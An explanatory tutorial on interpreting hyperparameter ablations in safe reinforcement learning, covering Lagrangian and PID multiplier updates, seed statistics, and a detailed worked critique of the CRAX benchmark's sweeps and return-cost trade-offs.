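# How to read hyperparameter ablations in safe reinforcement learning when results differ between environments

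## Safe reinforcement learning and what a hyperparameter ablation measures

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward for the result. Its rule for picking actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts penalties for things like collisions or speeding. The agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping its cost under a limit.

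Safe reinforcement learning methods have settings, called hyperparameters, that a researcher fixes before training. Papers often include a hyperparameter ablation, or sensitivity sweep, which changes one hyperparameter and holds the rest fixed, usually in several simulated tasks. The results often differ between tasks. For example, a higher value helps in one task and hurts in another, and the paper concludes that the method is insensitive to the setting. That conclusion may be right, but there could be other explanations for the same results.

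### The constrained decision problem

An environment is one simulated task, with its own robot, reward and cost. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a widely used collection of environments. In its Goal task, a robot drives to a series of target positions, and the episode's cost grows whenever the robot enters a hazard zone. In its Velocity tasks, a walking robot earns more reward the faster it moves, but its speed is constrained. In both, the quickest way to get more reward also tends to increase cost.

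The standard mathematical form of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The constrained version adds a cost function $c$ and a cost limit $d$. Each policy $\pi$ then has an expected return and an expected cost,

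$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy is feasible if its average cost is at or below the limit, even if it exceeds the limit in some episodes. For example, ignoring discounting, a policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth averages 20, so it is feasible under a limit of 25. The constraint is binding if an agent that pursued only reward would exceed the limit. When the constraint isn't binding, the part of the method that enforces safety has little effect, and changing its settings may not affect the results.

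### The multiplier and its update rules

Lagrangian methods, a very common family, fold the constraint into the objective. They attach a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, to the cost:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Training searches for the policy that maximises this expression and the multiplier $\lambda$ that minimises it. The term $\lambda d$ is constant for any fixed $\lambda$, so the agent is in effect learning an ordinary task with reward $r - \lambda c$. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the multiplier as a price on violating the constraint. If $\lambda$ is too low, the agent accepts collisions to gain reward, and if it is too high, the agent barely moves.

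Nobody knows the right price in advance, so most methods adjust it during training. The plain version is a gradient update,

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \big(\lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)_+,$$

where $k$ counts updates, $\eta$ is a step size, and the subscript $+$ means that a negative result becomes zero. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01, a policy with an average cost of 35 pushes the multiplier up by 0.1, and one with an average cost of 20 brings it down by 0.05.

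This rule reacts late. Suppose the cost falls over three updates from 45 to 35 to 27. The agent is already correcting itself, yet the multiplier goes up each time, because each cost is still above 25. By the time it stops climbing it is too high, the agent turns overcautious, the multiplier sinks, and the cycle starts over. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw such oscillations, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in a majority of the environments of Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. They recognised the gradient rule as what control engineers call integral control, and added the two terms that usually go with it. The result is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) update:

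$$\lambda_k = \big(K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big)_+,$$

with $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$, $I_k = (I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)_+$ and $\partial_k = (J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1}))_+$. The three gains do the following:

- $K_P$ (proportional) responds to the size of the current violation and damps oscillations.
- $K_I$ (integral) responds to the accumulated violation and removes any excess that persists.
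- $K_D$ (derivative) responds to a rising cost, even before the cost reaches the limit.

In the example, the proportional term shrinks from $20K_P$ to $2K_P$ as the cost falls, so the penalty eases in time. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives back the gradient rule. But there are now three gains to choose instead of one step size, so a reader will reasonably want to know how much the choice matters.

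Other safe control methods intervene on the agent's actions. A safety filter replaces a risky action with a safe one. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes how this is sometimes done by solving a small optimisation problem. A control barrier function limits how fast the system may approach the edge of its safe region, and a shield blocks actions that would break a rule written in formal logic. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such mechanisms are often used to enforce limits that must hold at every step. Researchers ablate the settings of these mechanisms, such as the width of a safety margin, in the same way.

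### How an ablation table comes about

The researcher starts from a base configuration, which sets every hyperparameter to its default value. She picks one hyperparameter and a few values around its default, then trains an agent from scratch with each value in each environment. The outcome also depends on the seed, the number that initializes the random number generator and so determines things like the network's initial weights and the agent's early random moves. She therefore repeats each run with several seeds and averages the results. Each average is one cell of the table, and the difference between two settings' averages in the same environment is an effect.

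Three seeds per cell is common. The hyperparameter sweeps in *CRAX*, a safe reinforcement learning benchmark by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), use three seeds in each of three environments. Limited compute explains both the small number of seeds and the habit of changing one setting at a time. With five hyperparameters and three values each, varying one at a time takes 11 configurations (the base plus two alternatives for each hyperparameter), while trying every combination takes 243. With three environments and three seeds, that is 99 training runs against 2,187. However, effects measured one at a time hold only near the base configuration. A hyperparameter that makes no difference at the default learning rate might make a big difference at another.

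### Five returns and what they say about a mean

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) treats an algorithm's performance as a random variable and each seed's result as one sample of it. If five seeds of one setting give returns of 23, 27, 31, 34 and 35, those returns are five samples of the same variable.

The mean is 30, and the five values differ from it by −7, −3, 1, 4 and 5. The squares of these differences sum to 100. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of seeds, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 5. It describes how far a single run typically lands from the mean, and adding seeds does not shrink it.

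The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of seeds, here $5/\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains that it describes the precision of the mean, or how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment with new seeds. Unlike the standard deviation, the standard error shrinks as seeds are added, but halving it takes four times as many seeds.

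A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error, using a procedure that captures the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. In large samples, it extends about two standard errors either side of the mean. With five seeds, the multiplier is 2.78 because the standard deviation is estimated from only five numbers. A cell that a table would print as "30" therefore has a wide interval, from 23.8 to 36.2.

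Some papers report the mean plus or minus one standard error. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, this range gives 68% confidence in large samples but only 58% with three values. In simulations in *Guidelines for selecting variability measure in limited-size ANOVA experiments* (Gabbrielli, Valkama and colleagues, 2026), standard deviations estimated from two or three values varied widely and were too low on average, so similar results from three seeds are weak evidence that a setting is stable.

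Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of one algorithm on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and found mean returns of 3,523 and 4,905 with five seeds each. They calculated that if the true difference were that large, a test at the usual 5% threshold would miss it 51% of the time with five seeds each and 19% of the time with ten. For the usual target of 80% power, *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives 16 seeds per setting to detect a difference of one standard deviation, and each halving of the difference roughly quadruples the number. If returns have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a difference of 5 points therefore takes 16 seeds per setting, and detecting a difference of 2.5 takes 63.

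### One table, three explanations

Here is an invented ablation of the proportional gain. Each cell is the mean return over three seeds, and every cost is below the limit.

| $K_P$ | Environment A | Environment B | Environment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 | 23 | 42 |
| 1 (base) | 30 | 26 | 40 |
| 10 | 33 | 22 | 41 |

The best gain differs between environments. Raising the gain from 1 to 10 adds 3 points in environment A, subtracts 4 in B and adds 1 in C. At least three explanations could account for this table.

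The pattern could be noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5, as in the earlier example, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 4.1, and no effect of moving away from the base is larger than that. The gain might have no effect, in which case the best setting would change with new seeds. Seeds alone can produce larger differences than these. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah with identical hyperparameters, split the runs into two groups of five, and got two clearly different average learning curves. Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five runs of another algorithm, using identical code, and got a p-value of 0.031, meaning that a gap at least that large should occur about 3% of the time when there is no true difference. That was an unlucky draw, because when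 they repeatedly split a pool of 42 runs of a single algorithm, the better of their two tests gave false positives only slightly more often than the nominal 5%. But at that rate, an ablation with sixty comparisons should produce about three false positives by chance if there are no true differences. A repeat with fresh seeds in which the pattern fails to return would support the noise explanation.

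The effect could also be real and depend on the environment. Statisticians call variation in the true effect heterogeneity. If the true effect is positive in one environment and negative in another, they call it a qualitative interaction, or sign reversal. Reward scale is one reason to expect heterogeneity. Stooke and colleagues point out that if two environments are identical except that rewards are ten times larger in one, the best policy is the same in both, but the multiplier and all three gains must be ten times larger in the environment with larger rewards to produce the same training. Unless the method corrects for scale, a gain of 1 is therefore a different intervention in A than in B.

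In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents at 25 fixed values of the multiplier in eight environments, with ten seeds for each value. The value at which the average cost met a given limit varied between environments. Their comparison of the gradient and PID updates is less clear-cut. In the Circle environment, the gradient update's return was 1.1 points higher than PID's at a cost limit of 10 but 4.3 points lower at a limit of 25. The standard errors of these differences, calculated from the published standard deviations, are about 2.3 and 3.3, so this reversal could easily be noise. To establish a reversal between environments, a researcher needs enough seeds to determine the sign of the effect in each one, and ideally a mechanism from which to predict that sign.

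The true effects could also be too small to matter. For example, changing the gain might raise the return by half a point in one environment and lower it by half a point in another, which wouldn't justify retuning a robot. This is what "insensitive" means, and it requires stronger evidence than the other explanations. Researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would still be unimportant (the equivalence margin), then run enough seeds for the whole confidence interval of each effect to fit inside that margin. A non-significant test isn't enough, because a test with low power is usually non-significant whether or not there is an effect.

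More than one explanation can apply at once. The loss in environment B could be real while the differences in A and C are noise. With three seeds per cell and a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for an effect extends about 11 points either way, so the observed 4-point loss in B could reflect anything from a true loss of 15 points to a true gain of 7.

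## Checking what each number in the table stands for

The invented table above came with a one-line description of its cells. For a published table, a reader often has to gather the same details from a caption, an experiments section and an appendix, and some may be missing. It helps to gather them before computing any statistics, because a difference between two cells may come from the hyperparameter, or from one cell averaging fewer runs or being measured earlier in training.

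### The CRAX sweeps

The hyperparameter sweeps in CRAX make a good worked example, partly because the paper also contains repeats of several configurations. Tomilin and colleagues took their general default settings from Brax, a physics simulation library. Those defaults came from tuning on unconstrained locomotion, so the team ran two sweeps to look for better values and to find out how much the choice matters. Both sweeps change one hyperparameter at a time, with three seeds, in the easiest versions of three environments:

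- In Point Goal, a small spherical robot travels to a series of targets among hazards.
- In Point Push, the same robot pushes a block into a target region.
- In Reacher Reach, a two-link arm reaches for a target while keeping every part of itself off the hazards.

The first sweep varies general settings such as the learning rate and trains for 300 million steps. The second varies the settings of five methods' safety mechanisms and trains for 500 million steps. PPOLag adds the gradient multiplier update to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPOPID adds the PID multiplier update to PPO instead. P3O penalises cost above the limit, with a weight $\kappa$ that grows while the agent exceeds that limit. PPOSauté adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes. FOCOPS keeps each new policy close to the last one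 while bounding its expected cost.

These are the details to look up, with the answers for the second sweep:

| Detail | CRAX safety-specific sweep |
|---|---|
| Training runs per cell | 3 |
| Error bar | none, only means |
| Source of the returns | training episodes, according to the appendix |
| Training budget | 500 million steps |
| Values per hyperparameter | 3, including the base |
| Origin of the base | defaults, not tuned on these environments |

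### Training runs and error bars

The number of training runs matters most. Papers often report it beside a much larger number, the number of evaluation episodes, which affects only how precisely each trained agent is measured. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a trained agent to one laboratory rat and the algorithm to the subspecies. Sending one rat through a maze a thousand times shows precisely how that rat performs, but very little about how other rats would.

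In safe reinforcement learning, an interval calculated across episodes can be much narrower than one calculated across seeds. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Lagrangian method with ten seeds to fly a simulated quadrotor through a loop under a ceiling, then tested each trained policy in 1,000 episodes. The quadrotor stayed safe in 58.6% of the 10,000 episodes. If those episodes were independent, the 95% interval would be about one percentage point either way. But some seeds produced far safer policies than others. When Yun and colleagues averaged the safety rates of the middle half of the seeds, they got 64.3%, with an interval from 19% to 100%. The second interval is the relevant one for an ablation, because each new setting requires a new training run.

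Repeating the evaluation of one trained model doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains language-model agents to work in a computer terminal, reports a standard deviation over three complete evaluations of the same trained model. The paper states that this measures evaluation variability, and that measuring variability between trained policies requires separate training runs. Not every paper is so explicit, so a reader who sees "± 0.5 over 3 runs" should check whether the runs were separate training runs or repeated evaluations of one model.

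Readers also need to check which quantity follows the ± sign. If three seeds give returns of 20, 30 and 40, a table could show the result as 30 ± 10 (the standard deviation), 30 ± 5.8 (the standard error) or 30 ± 24.8 (the 95% confidence interval, using the multiplier of 4.303 that Patterson and colleagues give for three runs). Under the conference checklist reproduced in *SEAR* (2026), a paper on learning sequences of actions, authors should state whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error, and which sources of variation it captures. Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors.

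The CRAX sweep tables contain only means, so a reader can't tell whether the three runs behind a value of 30 were 20, 30 and 40 or 29, 30 and 31. The reader has to judge the noise from other parts of the paper.

### The policy that produced the return

A training run produces many policies, and their returns don't rise steadily. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO with 30 seeds in each of seven environments and estimated the return of every policy along the way. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the current policy's return was typically 44% of the way down from the best policy's so far to the average policy's. In a lunar-lander task, it was 2% of the way down. In about two thirds of their comparisons, choosing the policy that did best in separate validation episodes gave a better policy than the common practice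 of taking the last one.

A table of best checkpoints (saved policies) and a table of final policies can differ even when they come from the same runs. The difference is larger in some environments than in others, so readers could mistake it for a hyperparameter effect that depends on the environment.

Taking the best checkpoint's score also tends to bias results upward. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, compares each run's best checkpoint with the mean of its last five. The best checkpoint scored 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points higher on average, depending on the method. Part of this gap is real decline late in training. When the task was closing a dishwasher, one method's runs peaked at 97.0% success on average and ended at 27.2%. The rest is luck, because the highest of about 20 noisy scores is usually an overestimate. The benchmark reports the mean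 of the last five because that rule prevents researchers from choosing checkpoints after seeing the scores.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, recomputes its results under three checkpoint rules. The main advantages survive, but several results that differ by less than a point change order. Ablation tables tend to contain differences of that size. The paper also notes that most papers in that literature don't specify the rule. In safe reinforcement learning, the "best" checkpoint is also ambiguous, since it might mean the one with the highest return or the one with the highest return among feasible checkpoints.

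Patterson and colleagues point out that if returns are still rising when training stops, the experiment measures early learning. A setting that only speeds up learning would then look like one that leads to a better policy. CRAX has some evidence of unfinished learning. On Reacher Reach, the base configuration of PPOLag averages 38.0 in the 300-million-step sweep and 56.8 in the 500-million-step sweep, and the other three methods in both sweeps also score higher with the longer budget. On Point Goal, no method gains more than 0.6. At 300 million steps, faster learning may therefore still raise scores on Reacher Reach when returns on Point Goal have already levelled off.

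Training for the same number of steps also gives different numbers of episodes in different environments. An episode lasts 200 steps in Reacher Reach, 1,000 in Point Goal and 2,000 in Point Push, so 500 million steps amount to about 2.5 million, 500,000 and 250,000 full episodes, respectively. Because episode lengths and rewards differ, a gain of 10 points on Reacher Reach is not comparable to a gain of 10 points on Point Goal.

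### The values tried and the choice of base

With three values per hyperparameter, a row can only rise, fall, peak in the middle or dip in the middle, and random numbers will always produce one of those shapes. The spacing between the values also matters. For PPOPID, Tomilin and colleagues tried proportional gains of 1, 10 and 30, which go down from the base by a factor of ten but up only by a factor of three. For PPOSauté, they tried discounts on the safety budget of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999. A discount of $\gamma$ corresponds to a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so these similar-looking values stand for horizons of 20, 100 and 1,000 steps. It is unsurprising that PPOSauté's return on Point Goal ranges from 36.9 down to −0.6 across its three discounts, while PPOPID's barely changes across its three gains. Which method appears "more sensitive" depends heavily on how widely the researcher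 varied each hyperparameter.

Patterson and colleagues recommend checking where the best value falls in the tested range. If it is at the end, the range was probably too narrow, and performance beyond it is unknown. They also consider insensitivity hard to demonstrate, because it requires testing many values across a wide range.

In the first CRAX sweep, PPOPID's best return on Point Push came at the edge of the range tested for PPO's clip setting, which controls how far an update can shift the policy. Lowering the clip from its base value of 0.3 to 0.1, the smallest value in the sweep, raised the return from 31.4 to 81.4. An even smaller clip might do better. The second sweep keeps the clip at 0.3, so on Point Push it measures the effect of the PID gains on an agent that collects about a quarter of the return it could get with a different clip. The gains might matter more, or less, for an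 agent that has learned the task properly.

Tuning the base on the same environments creates a different problem, because the winning setting's measured return tends to be too high. Suppose five settings have identical true returns, and each three-seed mean has a standard error of 5.8. On average, the highest of the five means will be about 6.7 points above the true return. If the researcher makes that setting the base and reuses its runs in the ablation, every alternative will look worse. Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias, and suggest running the chosen setting again with new seeds and reporting only the new runs. Those runs give an unbiased estimate of the chosen setting's return, but they can't show that it was the best choice.

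A reader should also check whether all environments use the same base settings. If the base were tuned separately for each environment, "doubling the learning rate" would mean something different in each column. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) evaluates algorithms by the single setting that does best across a group of environments, and warns that tuning with few seeds leads to incorrect claims.

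The CRAX base existed before the sweeps, so it was not chosen for its results in them. Picking the best cell now and quoting its return would introduce selection bias. For example, the highest PPOPID return on Reacher Reach in the second sweep, 81.2 at a proportional gain of 1, is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate.

### One base cell in several rows

Because a one-at-a-time sweep starts every row from the same base configuration, a researcher normally trains the base once and prints its result in every row. In the second CRAX sweep, the base results in both PPOPID rows are identical to the last digit for return and cost in all three environments, so they must come from the same runs. The table has 27 lines but only 23 different configurations.

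Four of its rows show why this matters. Each number is a mean return over three seeds:

| Method and environment | Hyperparameter (values) | Lower | Base | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOPID, Point Push | $K_P$ (1, 10, 30) | 37.4 | 20.8 | 30.1 |
| PPOPID, Point Push | $K_I$ (0.001, 0.01, 0.1) | 38.2 | 20.8 | 36.3 |
| P3O, Reacher Reach | initial $\kappa$ (0.001, 0.01, 0.1) | 66.5 | 31.4 | 76.5 |
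| P3O, Reacher Reach | growth factor of $\kappa$ (1.05, 1.1, 1.3) | 39.9 | 31.4 | 67.5 |

On Point Push, both PPOPID gains seem to have a bad value in the middle, but both dips come from the same low base mean of 20.8, so the second row does not confirm the first. If the base mean had been 35, the four effects would have been 2.4, −4.9, 3.2 and 1.3 instead of 16.6, 9.3, 17.4 and 15.5. P3O shows the same pattern on Reacher Reach, where a base mean of 31.4 makes every alternative look like an improvement.

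Two effects measured against the same base are correlated. Let $B$ be the base mean and $A$ and $C$ the means of two alternatives, all independent and with variance $v$. The effects $A-B$ and $C-B$ each have variance $2v$, and their covariance is $v$ because both include $B$. Their correlation is therefore 0.5, even if neither setting changes the true mean.

A dip in both rows is therefore less surprising than it looks. If none of the settings matters, the base is one of five equivalent means and has a one in five chance of being the lowest. If each row had its own base, the chance of two dips would be one in nine. PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS each have two rows in three environments, which makes nine groups of five means. The base is the lowest in three of these groups (the third is FOCOPS on Reacher Reach, by a tenth of a point), compared with about two expected by chance alone.

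Comparing the two ends of a row, without the base, shows how much of the apparent effect depends on one cell, though it can't detect a real dip or peak. For PPOPID on Point Push, the ends differ by 7.3 for $K_P$ and 1.9 for $K_I$, much less than their differences from the base. In the first CRAX sweep, the base appears in up to five rows per method, so an unlucky base result there would distort even more of the table.

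### Repeats of the base configuration

The best way to find out whether a base configuration was unlucky is to run it again. Since the configuration hasn't changed, any difference between the two results must come from the seeds or from differences in how the researchers trained and measured the agents. An ablation effect no larger than the difference between repeats needs better evidence.

CRAX contains such repeats, although it doesn't label them as repeats. The base configuration appears in the first sweep, the second sweep, and the main results, which use ten seeds and 500 million steps. Each entry in the table below gives the mean returns in that order. The first sweep leaves out PPOSauté.

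| Method | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 33.9 / 34.5 / 34.3 | 25.3 / 32.1 / 26.6 | 38.0 / 56.8 / 100.2 |
| PPOPID | 34.0 / 34.6 / 34.0 | 31.4 / 20.8 / 17.2 | 48.8 / 67.9 / 89.4 |
| P3O | 34.3 / 34.5 / 33.6 | 34.0 / 47.9 / 47.7 | 28.9 / 31.4 / 98.6 |
| FOCOPS | 36.8 / 37.2 / 37.2 | 50.3 / 52.8 / 64.3 | 112.9 / 120.7 / 149.4 |
| PPOSauté | – / 34.6 / 33.9 | – / 16.6 / 41.7 | – / 24.8 / 176.6 |

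The first number comes from agents that trained for less time, so it isn't an exact repeat. If the two sweeps also used the same seed numbers, the shorter runs may nearly duplicate the first part of the longer ones. The second and third numbers are the more useful pair.

On Point Goal, that pair of repeats never differs by more than 0.9. PPOPID's returns in the second sweep range only from 34.2 to 34.8 there, so they don't show which of its settings is better. Raising one FOCOPS setting, the weight that keeps successive policies close together, lowers the return from 37.2 to 34.0. That drop is probably real, because it is more than three times the largest difference between the repeats.

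In Reacher Reach, the return falls from 56.8 to 50.7 to 40.6 as the step size of PPOLag's multiplier rises from 3 to 10 to 30. This apparent trend is small compared with the difference between the two tables for the unchanged base, which returned 56.8 in one and 100.2 in the other. That difference is more than twice as large as the whole trend.

A difference in protocol is at least as plausible an explanation for this as noise from having only three seeds. The appendix describes the reported returns as coming from training episodes, while the main experiments section describes testing the final policy in 128 evaluation episodes. Seed noise is also possible, since Tomilin and colleagues found in a separate study with 20 seeds that three runs can agree misleadingly well on Reacher Reach. However, all five methods scored higher on Reacher Reach in the ten-seed table, which would happen once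 in 32 times if each were equally likely to move up or down. This isn't strong evidence against seed noise, because Reacher Reach was singled out only after looking at all three environments, and on Point Push two methods went up and three went down.

The difference may come from the randomness that the agent adds to its actions during training to explore. If the evaluation switched this off, as is common, the arm would be steadier, which would help in Reacher Reach because it gives a bonus for getting very close to the target. Steadiness would help less in Point Goal. However, Echevarrieta and colleagues note that estimates from training data can be too optimistic, which would have the opposite effect. PPOSauté's jump from 24.8 to 176.6 is so large that the two results may come from different configurations, particularly as its cost on Point Push also rose from 48 to 244.

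A change of protocol that adds the same amount to every cell doesn't affect the differences between cells in a table, but seed noise does. The increases on Reacher Reach range from 21.5 for PPOPID to 151.8 for PPOSauté, so a constant shift can't fully explain them. Anyone with the sweep's saved policies could distinguish a protocol change from seed noise without further training, by evaluating each policy in 128 episodes and comparing the results with the printed returns.

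It would be a mistake to replace only a suspicious base result in the sweep with its ten-seed counterpart. For P3O on Reacher Reach, this would turn the dip into a peak, with 98.6 above all four alternatives, but the alternatives might also rise under the ten-seed protocol. The higher ten-seed result does make it more likely that the base in the sweep was unlucky. For PPOPID on Point Push, the ten-seed mean of 17.2 is even lower than the suspicious 20.8, which makes an unlucky base less likely. The dip in both rows could therefore be real, although it would be odd for the gain to work better both above and below its base value. Settling this would require training the neighbouring settings with ten seeds and measuring them in the same way as the ten-seed base.

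## Reading return and cost together

The comparisons so far used returns alone. But each cell of a safe reinforcement learning ablation also has a cost, and a setting can raise the return just by letting the agent take more risks. PPOSauté's budget discount in the second CRAX sweep is a good example. Each entry below gives the mean return, then the mean cost, and the cost limit is 25:

| Budget discount | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
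|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36.9 / 99.8 | 54.7 / 84.5 | 194.4 / 102.2 |
| 0.99 (base) | 34.6 / 93.6 | 16.6 / 48.4 | 24.8 / 12.1 |
| 0.999 | −0.6 / 0.2 | −5.1 / 4.0 | 34.4 / 11.4 |

A discount of 0.95 gives PPOSauté its highest return in all three environments, but the cost is three to four times the limit in each. In the main CRAX results, ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, has a return of 36.6 and a cost of 100.4 on Point Goal. PPOSauté with a discount of 0.95 therefore behaves much as if it had no constraint.

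### The return-cost plane

It helps to plot each cell as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis, return on the vertical axis, and a vertical line at the cost limit. The highest returns that policies can achieve at each cost form a curve called the Pareto frontier. A policy on the frontier can't increase its return without also increasing its cost, while a policy below it could improve one without worsening the other.

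Changing a hyperparameter moves a cell's point. Here are four such moves from the CRAX sweeps:

| Change | Environment | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag, clip from 0.3 to 0.1 | Point Push | 25.3 → 81.2 | 24.6 → 24.9 |
| P3O, initial $\kappa$ from 0.01 to 0.1 | Reacher Reach | 31.4 → 76.5 | 25.4 → 22.6 |
| PPOLag, multiplier step size from 10 to 30 | Reacher Reach | 50.7 → 40.6 | 22.3 → 28.3 |
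| P3O, growth factor of $\kappa$ from 1.1 to 1.3 | Point Push | 47.9 → 28.8 | 25.3 → 22.5 |

Lowering PPOLag's clip more than triples the return at almost the same cost, so the agent must have moved closer to the frontier. Raising P3O's initial $\kappa$ improves both return and cost, and raising PPOLag's step size worsens both, though with three seeds, either result could be noise. In the last row, return and cost both fall. The agent may have become more cautious and moved along the frontier, in which case neither setting is better in itself.

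To judge a trade like this, a reader needs a rough idea of the frontier's slope near the base configuration. Call the slope $s$, the return that one extra unit of cost buys. If a setting changes the return by $\Delta R$ and the cost by $\Delta C$, the change in cost accounts for about $s\,\Delta C$, and the remainder,

$$\Delta R - s\,\Delta C,$$

is movement towards or away from the frontier. For example, suppose the slope is 0.5 and a new setting adds 4 points of return and 6 units of cost. The agent bought 3 of those points with extra cost, so the setting itself is worth only 1.

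P3O's growth factor shows why the size of the slope matters as well as the direction of the move. Across its three values on Point Push, the return falls from 63.3 to 47.9 to 28.8 while the cost falls from 26.2 to 25.3 to 22.5. If this were a move along the frontier, lowering the cost by one unit would lower the return by about 9 points. That is hard to believe, because in the main results on Point Push, PPO has a return of 64.5 at a cost of 227.7, and FOCOPS has almost the same return at a cost of 24.4. More likely, a fast-growing penalty makes it harder to learn to push the block, or three seeds gave a misleading trend.

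Researchers estimate the frontier from the agents they manage to train, so their estimate depends on the algorithm and training budget as well as the environment. In a preliminary comparison with five seeds, Spoor and colleagues found that soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience, produced a different curve from PPO in the Circle environment.

### A limit with only one safe side

Higher return is always better, but lower cost only matters until the policy meets the cost limit. With a limit of 25, policies with average costs of 5 and 24 both pass. Lowering the cost from 24 to 5 is no improvement under the stated problem, and it may mean the agent is giving up return by staying so far below the limit. Someone who values the extra margin can set a lower limit.

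When a policy's cost is close to the limit, a tiny difference can change whether it counts as safe. Tomilin and colleagues count a policy as safe if its cost is below 25. In their main results on Point Goal, FOCOPS has a return of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, while PPOLag has a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS therefore counts as unsafe, and PPOLag wins in this environment despite its lower return. The costs differ by only 0.2, less than 1% of the limit, and new seeds could easily reverse that difference.

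A sweep that reports only "safe" or "unsafe" could therefore show a reversal between environments when the cost has barely moved in any of them. Authors should print the cost itself, with its uncertainty. (Showing that a cost is reliably below the limit takes a one-sided test, which comes up later with claims of insensitivity.)

### The slope of the frontier as restrictiveness

Spoor and colleagues call a cost limit restrictive where the frontier between return and cost is steep, because a small cut in the allowed cost then causes a large loss of return. Where the frontier is flat, the agent can become safer with almost no loss of return.

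The slope also has a direct connection to the Lagrange multiplier. Write $R(C)$ for the highest return achievable at cost $C$. An agent with a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ maximises $R(C) - \lambda C$. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so

$$\frac{dR}{dC} = \lambda.$$

A fixed multiplier $\lambda$ selects the point on a smoothly curving frontier where return rises by $\lambda$ points per additional unit of cost. Training agents with many fixed multipliers traces out the frontier.

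Spoor and colleagues did this with a sweep of 25 fixed multipliers in four navigation and four velocity environments from Safety-Gymnasium. They also trained agents at two cost limits, setting the multiplier in three ways: with the gradient update, with the PID update, and at the fixed value their sweep suggested for that limit. They ran each of the 31 configurations per environment with ten seeds, for 2,480 training runs in total.

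The frontiers had different shapes. The paper describes Circle's as steep at costs below about 20 and flatter above that. Button's was nearly straight. Hopper's was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

For the agents with the gradient update, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 in the Goal environment cut the average return from 22.8 to 6.6 and the cost from 25.5 to 9.1, a loss of about one point of return per unit of cost. In Circle, the same change cut the cost from 19.9 to 9.6, but the return went from 41.8 to 42.4, a difference well within the noise. The limit of 10 was therefore very restrictive in Goal but hardly restrictive in Circle.

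Different reward scales don't explain all of this variation. Spoor and colleagues used a correction, proposed by Stooke and colleagues, that balances the influence of reward and cost on the policy update. The fixed multiplier they chose for a cost limit of 25 still ranged from 0.73 in Push to 4.33 in Button.

Slopes are hard to compare between environments because they depend on the units of return and cost. In the Walker2d velocity environment, raising the cost limit from 25 to 400 gained about 0.8 points of return per unit of cost, close to the figure for Goal. But return rose only 9% in Walker2d, for about 17 times the cost, while in Goal it more than tripled for less than three times the cost.

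The CRAX results also suggest that the frontiers flatten as cost rises. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

### Why tightening can help in one environment and hurt in another

Many safety settings make the agent more or less cautious. Suppose a higher value of some setting lowers the cost by $\delta$ in every environment. If it had no other effect, the return would fall by about $s\,\delta$, which is large where the frontier is steep and close to zero where it is flat. The effect on return would vary in size between environments but never change sign.

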